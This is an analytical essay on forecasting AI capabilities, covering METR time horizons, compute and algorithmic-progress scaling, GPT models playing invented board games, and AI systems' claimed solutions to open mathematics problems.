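Mistakes that build up over a long task explain part of the gap. If GPT-5's risk of a fatal mistake had been the same for every minute a task takes a person, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. The measured horizon is shorter because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

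If each of these tasks had a 50 per cent success rate, all six attempts would have the same outcome on only 3 per cent of them, far fewer than observed. The model reaches 80 per cent only at lengths where few tasks contain anything it can't do at all.

### Does compute set the horizon?

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's 50% time horizons against Epoch's estimates of training compute. Ten times as much compute went with a horizon about five times as long, and compute explained 73 per cent of the variation. When only four GPT models were included, the fit was better and the factor was 3.2.

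The title includes "kind of" because algorithms had also improved. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. The author was surprised that horizons correlated more closely with release date than with compute. Someone pointed out in a reply that this was partly because the sample contained only frontier models, and that a wider range of model sizes would plausibly show a stronger link with compute.

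Frontier models can't settle the matter, because their compute and their horizons both grew exponentially. Suppose the horizon Y and compute C follow

Y = Y₀ e^(at) and C = C₀ e^(bt)

where t is time and a and b are growth rates. Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

Y = Y₀ (C / C₀)^(a/b)

If two quantities grow exponentially at rates a and b, plotting the first against the second on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope a/b, whatever the reason for either trend. For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year, the balance of a savings account that pays 5 per cent annual interest grows by 8.4 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute would statistically explain all of the variation in the balance, even though it has no effect on the interest.

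Separating the effect of compute from that of time requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the rest from benchmark scores. A single slope on logarithmic axes fit all 30 data points quite well, with compute accounting for about 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). Adjusting for differences in data per parameter raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

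This is much better evidence of a causal link than the forum estimate, but it comes from only two model families, and the trend flattened somewhat at the high end. Estimating horizons from benchmark scores also assumes part of what is in question, because it would miss a model with excellent scores but a short horizon.

### What happens if compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know how far a slowdown in compute would delay longer horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, growth settles down to

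growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here γ is the slope of 0.45, and r is how fast algorithms improve relative to compute. The cited estimate of r at OpenAI is about 0.95. With compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured.

If growth in compute halves, growth in horizons halves too. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend, because more of the remaining progress would have to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling off in their data is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

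These dates already look too late. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons will reach a working month, about 170 hours, in seven or eight months. With the same constants, the formula gives that doubling time only if research compute grows about fourteenfold a year instead of fourfold.

The forum estimate has a similar problem. Lee gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of four minutes. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would have risen about 130-fold by September 2026. Under the forum's relation, which already includes some progress in algorithms, the horizon would then have grown 30-fold, to about two hours. The reported horizon of a working week is 20 times longer. OpenAI may have increased compute faster, and METR has changed its tasks, but a gap of this size suggests that the relation itself changed. One commenter predicted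 in 2025 that it would change once developers spent as much on RL as on pretraining.

Whitfill and colleagues also leave out AI systems that do research. They treat compute as the only limit on new algorithms and note that their forecast would fail if AI labour alone could drive progress. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If METR is right about what happened at Anthropic, AI labour now matters much more than that.

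### Long tasks and deep tasks

METR tries to ensure that its long tasks aren't just many short ones. It would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. This requires some serial depth, so growing time horizons are evidence of progress in serial depth too.

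But a long task doesn't have to contain hard steps. By the arithmetic that Sinha and colleagues used, a model could go from a 2-hour to a 40-hour horizon just by making a twentieth as many uncorrected mistakes per hour. GPT-5 failed some two-hour tasks every time and never failed others, which suggests that the rate of mistakes isn't the only factor. The tasks it always failed must contain something harder for it than an ordinary step. That could be a new idea, but it could equally be an unfamiliar tool or a format it handled badly.

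Almost all of METR's earlier tasks were also self-contained and had answers that a program could check, the kind of task that suits RL best. METR found that horizons in other fields have grown exponentially too, but from very different levels. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests on it.

Task length seems to be a fairly weak guide to difficulty in real research at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. In October, success was therefore 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. The gap between two kinds of work was much larger, at 54 points. Agents succeeded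 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models. However, some kinds of work may also involve longer tasks.

A curve like METR's, drawn through each month's two success rates, gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

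The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. A curve based on two points is very uncertain, but Naam, who had more detailed data and adjusted it for faulty or impossible tasks, also estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and 9 minutes for Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he says the gap is growing.

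If this pattern is real, agents are becoming able to do many more long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. METR had reported very similar 50% and 80% trends on its own tasks, so someone extrapolating from those tasks would not expect this pattern. However, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

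The November tests included tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same generation of models can do a week of programming, so a long time horizon doesn't guarantee good judgement. But models can improve at a task while still scoring zero on it, as the debate about emergence showed, and one round of tests can't show how fast they are improving.

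METR has also tested models on a task that gives partial credit. The task is based on a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that a further one per cent improvement costs about $2,500 of human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already very fast version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

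This is some evidence that the ability to find improvements grows along with the horizon. The competition's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. The models did best with small budgets and fell behind people as the budget grew. People with larger budgets can try less obvious ideas, whereas these models seem to have run out of useful things to try.

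## Whether current systems reason deeply on problems new to them

METR's speed-training task came from a competition in which people had already found most of the good ideas. Lunt wanted a test in which nobody starts with any good ideas, so in 2025 he invented some board games and had OpenAI's models play them against his friends and family.

### Ninety matches

Lunt describes the experiment in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* and expects an inexperienced player of a complex game to need new insights during the match.

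The six players were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a program that picked legal moves at random, and five people who counted as one player. No person played the same game twice, so the human side couldn't learn from one match to the next. Lunt used chess, Connect 4 and Go on a 9×9 board. For each, he invented a related game that seemed about as complex: Fantastical Chess, Hugs and Kisses, and Shove. Each player met every other player once at each game, for 15 matches per game and 90 in total. A win earned one point and a draw half a point. On every turn, the models received the rules, the earlier positions, a list of legal moves and an instruction to think very deeply.

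Lunt predicted that the models would differ less from each other on complex games than on simple ones. He also expected them to do worse against people on complex games, and worse on invented games than on classic ones.

| Games | Random | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (Connect 4, Hugs and Kisses) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Middling (Go, Shove) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
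| Complex (chess, Fantastical Chess) | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| All six games | 8 | 5.5 | 12 | 14 | 27 | 23.5 |
| The three invented games | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 14 | 9.5 |

GPT-5 won the tournament with 27 of a possible 30 points, against 23.5 for the humans. (Lunt gives win rates of 30 and 26 per cent because he divides by all 90 matches. Each player took part in only 30, so the rates are 90 and 78 per cent.)

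On the two most complex games, the humans led GPT-5 9.5 to 8, which Lunt considers clear support for his second prediction. But if GPT-5 had won its chess match against the humans, it would have led 9 to 8.5. That match was GPT-5's only chess loss, and the humans won all five of their chess matches. The humans' scores also varied a lot, from 4 points out of 5 at Connect 4 to 1 at Hugs and Kisses, where the random player got 2.

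The evidence for the first prediction is weaker still. The gap between the best and worst model was 7 points on the simple games, 9 on those of medium complexity and 5.5 on the complex ones. It was widest on the games of medium complexity, whereas one would expect it to shrink steadily as games get more complex if the models were limited by their ability to think deeply.

Lunt compares ratings instead of points. He uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a player with rating a beats a player with rating b with probability

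1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and then rescales the ratings to look like chess ratings. He warns that ratings from different sets of games aren't comparable, but goes on to compare how far apart they are. A player who wins every match would get an infinite rating if the software didn't pull the ratings together, so the size of a gap also depends on how hard it pulls.

A commenter objected that the models were clearly getting better at complex games. GPT-5 scored twice as many points on them as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Lunt replied that complex games also reward shallow thinking, so better calculation helps with them. That may be true, but then progress on complex games can't count against his view, which leaves only small differences in the gaps between models to test it.

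The third prediction failed. GPT-5 beat the humans 14 to 9.5 on the invented games and lost to them 13 to 14 on the classic ones. Lunt concluded that GPT-5 had memorised less chess than he had thought. But he mostly uses "depth" to mean novelty, so GPT-5's win on the invented games was the most relevant result.

Lunt's observations of the matches support him better than the scores do. GPT-4.1 lost its queen to a king that was the only enemy piece left, and even GPT-5 missed chances to win in one move. One of the human players kept pushing her own pieces off the board in Shove, then figured out how the game worked and came back to win. Lunt thinks the models kept following the same obvious strategies, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models hardly improved at Earthborne Rangers with practice. Still, these are one observer's impressions, and his expectations about which side would learn may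 have influenced them.

### Puzzles with textbook solutions

Before 2026, the best-known evidence against deep reasoning came from puzzles. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. They concluded that Transformers match pieces of a problem to patterns from training instead of learning the general method.

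*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, tested models trained to reason on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023. With enough disks, every model failed completely, even when the prompt explained the method. Critics replied that listing all the moves could exceed the models' output limits, that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

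Both studies test serial depth. Neither task needs a new idea, because every model's training data explains how to multiply and how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Their evidence about serial depth is also out of date. In Sinha and colleagues' test, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, twice as many as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, though the steps were of a different kind.

### Problems nobody had solved

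Open problems in mathematics are a better test of novelty because, if they really are open, no training text contains the answer. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

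In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had never published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models confidently produced proofs for all ten, two of which held up. OpenAI believed an internal model had solved six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. A second round tested four AI systems on ten new problems, and referees accepted at least one proof for seven of them.

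GPT-5.4 Pro was the first AI to solve a problem in Epoch AI's collection of open research problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* classifies the problem as "moderately interesting" and reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time.

After that, AI companies announced much larger results. In May, OpenAI said a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, which it hadn't yet released.

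It is hard to judge a model's ability from announcements of solved problems without knowing how many it attempted. Solving ten problems out of ten would show much more ability than solving ten out of ten thousand. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and hadn't said how many.

### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

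*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from about 650 open problems on his website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They had no internet access, but they could use mathematical software and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

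Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
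| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. That still seems modest for problems of this importance.

Lunt argued that finding an insight would take something like AlphaGo Zero's training, repeated for each new problem. Astra's parameters didn't change while it worked, and it found a disproof of problem 74 in every attempt, one of which cost $47. If this counts as an insight, a trained model can find one for far less than the millions of dollars AlphaGo Zero's training cost.

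Astra failed just as consistently on 56 of the other conjectures, solving none in 172 completed attempts. If these attempts had been independent and had an average success rate of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one solution would have been 97 per cent. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks were similar, with mostly consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. A forecaster who knew only Astra's average score would miss this split and overestimate how much a few more attempts could help.

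However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by a stronger OpenAI model.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Some groups contain only partial solutions, so the rate for complete solutions is lower.

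OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean versions. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, so that other researchers can see the limits of its ability.

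Models' proofs can contain significant mistakes when they aren't checked in Lean. The developers of OSVerify, a tool that looks for mistakes in mathematical papers, ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that the tool found a significant mistake in every preprint, and that human experts confirmed the mistakes. OpenAI's own models had missed them. The main conclusions survived revision (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026), so the models' ideas were evidently better than their details.

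In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and repaired it after OSVerify found a major error. Three more reviews by OpenAI's models found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. A model that can't recognise its own bad proofs benefits much less from extra attempts, because it can't reliably select a correct one.

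Lean solves most of this problem, but somebody still has to check that the Lean statement means what it should, because a mistaken statement can be much easier to prove than the real one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that researchers wrote in Lean and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. The library that supplied 50 of Epoch's 68 conjectures contains about 3,600 statements and had accepted 511 corrections by early October. Such mistakes are less likely in Epoch's set because Bloom knows these problems very well.

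In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", giving an infinite speed at some point. Quanta Magazine said the result had been checked in Lean. Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

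It is also unclear who came up with the Navier–Stokes method. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI started its work after learning of their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, the result shows that thousands of agents can carry out an enormous plan, but it is weaker evidence that they could have thought of it.

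### A hard problem that may be less hard

One of OpenAI's claims is about how hard search itself is. Suppose you have n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of those choices. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether any combination of choices meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

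On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had found a faster algorithm, which would make the exponential time hypothesis false. A running time of 2^√n, for example, would be subexponential (though this isn't the algorithm's actual running time). With 100 choices, it gives about a thousand steps, compared with 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic also announced a disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

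Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Two days after the announcement, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that nobody independent had validated the proof.

Lunt treats problems outside polynomial time as if they took exponential time. If the result holds, that is wrong for one of the most important problems in the field. The result wouldn't settle whether P equals NP, and OpenAI cautions that turning it into practical algorithms will take a lot more research. So the search for insights could still take a lot of compute, but Lunt would have even less reason to infer this from complexity theory.

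### Were the ideas new?

A problem can stay open for decades because it needs a brilliant idea, or because nobody tried very hard to solve it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier had stayed open for the second reason, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. They were obscure, and straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The unit distance conjecture is different because many mathematicians had studied it.

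The Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548, dates from 1962 and had also received a lot of attention. It concerns networks of points, with lines joining some pairs of them. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points.

Astra's proof is short enough to outline. Put the n points in some order, and mark a later point that has a line to the first one. If the network has m lines, there are

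2m × (n − 1)!

ways to do this over all orderings, because each line can connect the first point to the marked one in two directions, and the other points, together with the position of the mark, can be arranged in (n − 1)! ways. The difficult step, which Astra proved by building up the tree, is that a network without a given tree allows at most

(k − 2) × n!

ways. Comparing the two gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more lines must therefore contain the tree.

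This problem is a lot like the domino puzzle. The solution is short and uses nothing a student couldn't learn. The difficulty was in thinking of the right thing to count, and nobody had managed it in over sixty years. Demski's argument left open how much it costs to find such a combination of known facts. Here, the model Astra succeeded in one of three attempts, for $363.

Other results seem to rely more on combining existing ideas. The key step in one of Astra's August results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Scientific American concluded that the model's strength was superhuman patience in putting pieces together, not making a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem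 before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

Whether assembly counts as deep thinking depends on the definition. Lunt's first definition was making new and useful connections, and connecting two papers that nobody had connected before meets it. Someone who reserves "deep" for new theories can reasonably disagree, but by that standard most mathematicians don't think deeply either.

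*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is a rough survey of the October manuscripts. Xie had an AI system read the arguments in 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems were famous. The system identified the main devices in each proof and searched for earlier versions. Some of the central devices appeared to be new, including the one in the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well algorithms can approximate hard problems. Many others were new combinations, and the proofs commonly applied an established method where nobody had used it before. None of the 38 introduced a new foundational theory.

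These verdicts are provisional because they come from an AI system's reading and literature search, which could miss an earlier version of an idea, and because Xie didn't check the Lean proofs. Xie also found cases where a manuscript had rediscovered a known idea without citing it. A reader can't tell from the manuscript whether the model took the idea from its training data or found it again on its own.

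The "new combination" label can also make a result sound smaller than it is. Xie's survey classifies the main technique behind OpenAI's result on the Riemann hypothesis as a combination, leaning towards new. The hypothesis is a conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero, and OpenAI claims to have ruled out a large part of the remaining possibilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

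In November, Alpöge, now at Anthropic, said he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude's help. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which mainly relays a Financial Times article, adds that researchers had since verified the proof. That report of verification is second-hand, and such an important result needs better confirmation. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College called the claimed proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, though the same is true of nearly every proof by a person.

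Models have shown less ability to recognise what matters. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report from 4 December, outside researchers, not OpenAI's model, noticed that one of the model's proofs also solved a harder problem about the limits of computer circuits. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark tests solving problems, and that choosing the right question is often harder. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own questions, because the questions were so specific. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

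### Lunt's predictions with a year to go

Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027, so these scores are provisional.

| Prediction | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can't generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" | Wrong in mathematics, if the main results survive review |
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau | Looks wrong |
| AI isn't meaningfully improving itself | In doubt |
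| AI research isn't fully automated | Right so far |
| Models still reason in written text | Apparently right so far |
| AI stays on task much longer, especially on simple and well-specified work | Already right |

The first row matters most for the question of depth. All six attempts at problem 74 produced a disproof, and they used three different arguments between them, so accident is a poor explanation. Lunt could say that mathematics is a special case, much as Ruthenis and Narayanan did. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so the model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. In METR's November tests, models did badly on the tasks that depended on judgement.

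But after his board-game experiment, Lunt also wrote that the impressive achievements of the coming years wouldn't involve novel research. If he now excludes mathematics from novel research, he needs to say which research would count.

METR's findings at Anthropic count against Lunt's view of self-improvement, but outsiders can't properly check them. OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on research tasks of a few hours, so full automation of research is still some way off. The evidence on written reasoning is indirect. OpenAI's chief scientist says the company's models are still close to GPT-4 in serial depth, which they wouldn't be if they looped many times between tokens.

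### Did compute foretell this?

A forecaster who extrapolated only from the difficulty of the problems AI had already solved would have done rather well. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 models were solving problems designed for top human experts. Epoch thought models would likely soon solve problems nobody had solved, and they did. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher during 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. In mathematics, at least, progress up Amodei's ladder continued beyond learning known material and into original research.

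Neither of these shows a trend with compute. OpenAI's figures for its October results cover the work on each problem but not the model's training. Without the training compute, people outside the company can't tell whether the results fit such a trend.

The benchmark scores wouldn't have helped much either. Four of the five models Epoch tested scored zero, so there was no trend to extend until Astra scored 3 per cent. Hu and colleagues' method of counting rare successes would be too expensive here, because at $300 an attempt, even 10,000 attempts at one Erdős problem would cost $3 million.

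Announcement dates are also a bad guide to when an ability first appeared. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since reproduced one of the August results in an ordinary chat. Perhaps these models could already have done it but nobody had asked, or it may have helped that people now knew which answer to look for. If nobody had asked, part of the sudden progress in August came from people trying more problems.

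Lunt guessed that GPT-4.5 was at least a factor of a million short of deep thinking. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Astra was solving Erdős problems about eighteen months later. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it rose eightfold in that time. Including algorithmic improvements, which Epoch estimates at threefold a year, the effective increase was about 40-fold. OpenAI may have increased compute faster, but hardly a millionfold. Either the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture took no deep thinking, or Lunt's estimate of the gap was far too high.

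Researchers could use the 51 conjectures still open at the end of October to test forecasts based on difficulty. Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, with larger prizes for those he thought were harder or more important. If models solve the problems with smaller prizes first, human judgements of difficulty could help researchers predict which ones will be solved next, without knowing how much compute went into the models.

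## How algorithmic insights have arrived, and what compute had to do with it

People designed the models that found the proofs in Epoch's Erdős tests. Lunt has doubts about dates mainly because he thinks people's breakthroughs in AI design come essentially at random, so nobody can forecast them from the growth of compute. The last fifteen years give some evidence on whether such ideas arrive independently of compute.

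### Putting a number on an idea

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. If an old training method needed 10²¹ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) says that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

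Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress without rerunning the old method at full size. They take the improvement across a series of models, subtract the part that growth in compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. Any mistake about how much compute a developer used therefore affects the estimate, and compute figures for models since 2024 are very uncertain.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. If compute grows fourfold a year, Lunt's millionfold gap would close in nearly eight years at the lowest rate and in under four at the highest.

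### One large step and many small ones

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular ideas.

They swapped parts of a small modern Transformer for older ones, such as the optimizer or the method of encoding each token's position in the text, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained an LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time and was the standard design before the Transformer. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements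 partly overlap.

The total rises to about 76 if it also includes published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This total is about 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor when they compared the designs at several sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster with compute, so its lead over the LSTM grew. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the 2023 compute budget on the trend for notable models.

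| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms.) The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, Lunt's gap would close in six and a half years. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data may explain part of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

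Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate very far from their experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs well than on scaling Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The top two changes still accounted for most of the estimated progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent either way. Their study stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

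The result makes the usual yearly rates of algorithmic progress hard to interpret, because a steady rate can continue for years without any new ideas. Suppose developers only trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs would still rise by 63 per cent a year, because the Transformer's lead grows with scale, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of two.

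Both sides can cite these findings. One idea accounts for most of the gain, which looks more like Yudkowsky's few decisive insights than Christiano's many small ones. When one step dominates the total, the timing of progress is nearly as hard to predict as the timing of a single insight. But the idea was worth so much only because developers kept adding compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period amounted to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives for hardware in ten years.

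Compute may also help researchers recognise a good idea. An idea that helps only a little in a small test, or even makes the model worse, could be the best one at scale. A group that can run only small tests would discard it.

Another possibility, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Had compute stopped growing, they might have looked for ideas that help smaller models. If so, extrapolating from the past would overstate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay new ideas.

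### Four changes

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017. Its main mechanism, attention, came from work on machine translation about three years earlier, when researchers added it to networks that read one token at a time. The Transformer kept attention but dropped the one-at-a-time reading, so a computer could process all the tokens of a training text at once. The larger of the two main models took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer beat the LSTM even at tiny sizes, so somebody could probably have found it with less compute, though its lead would have looked less impressive.

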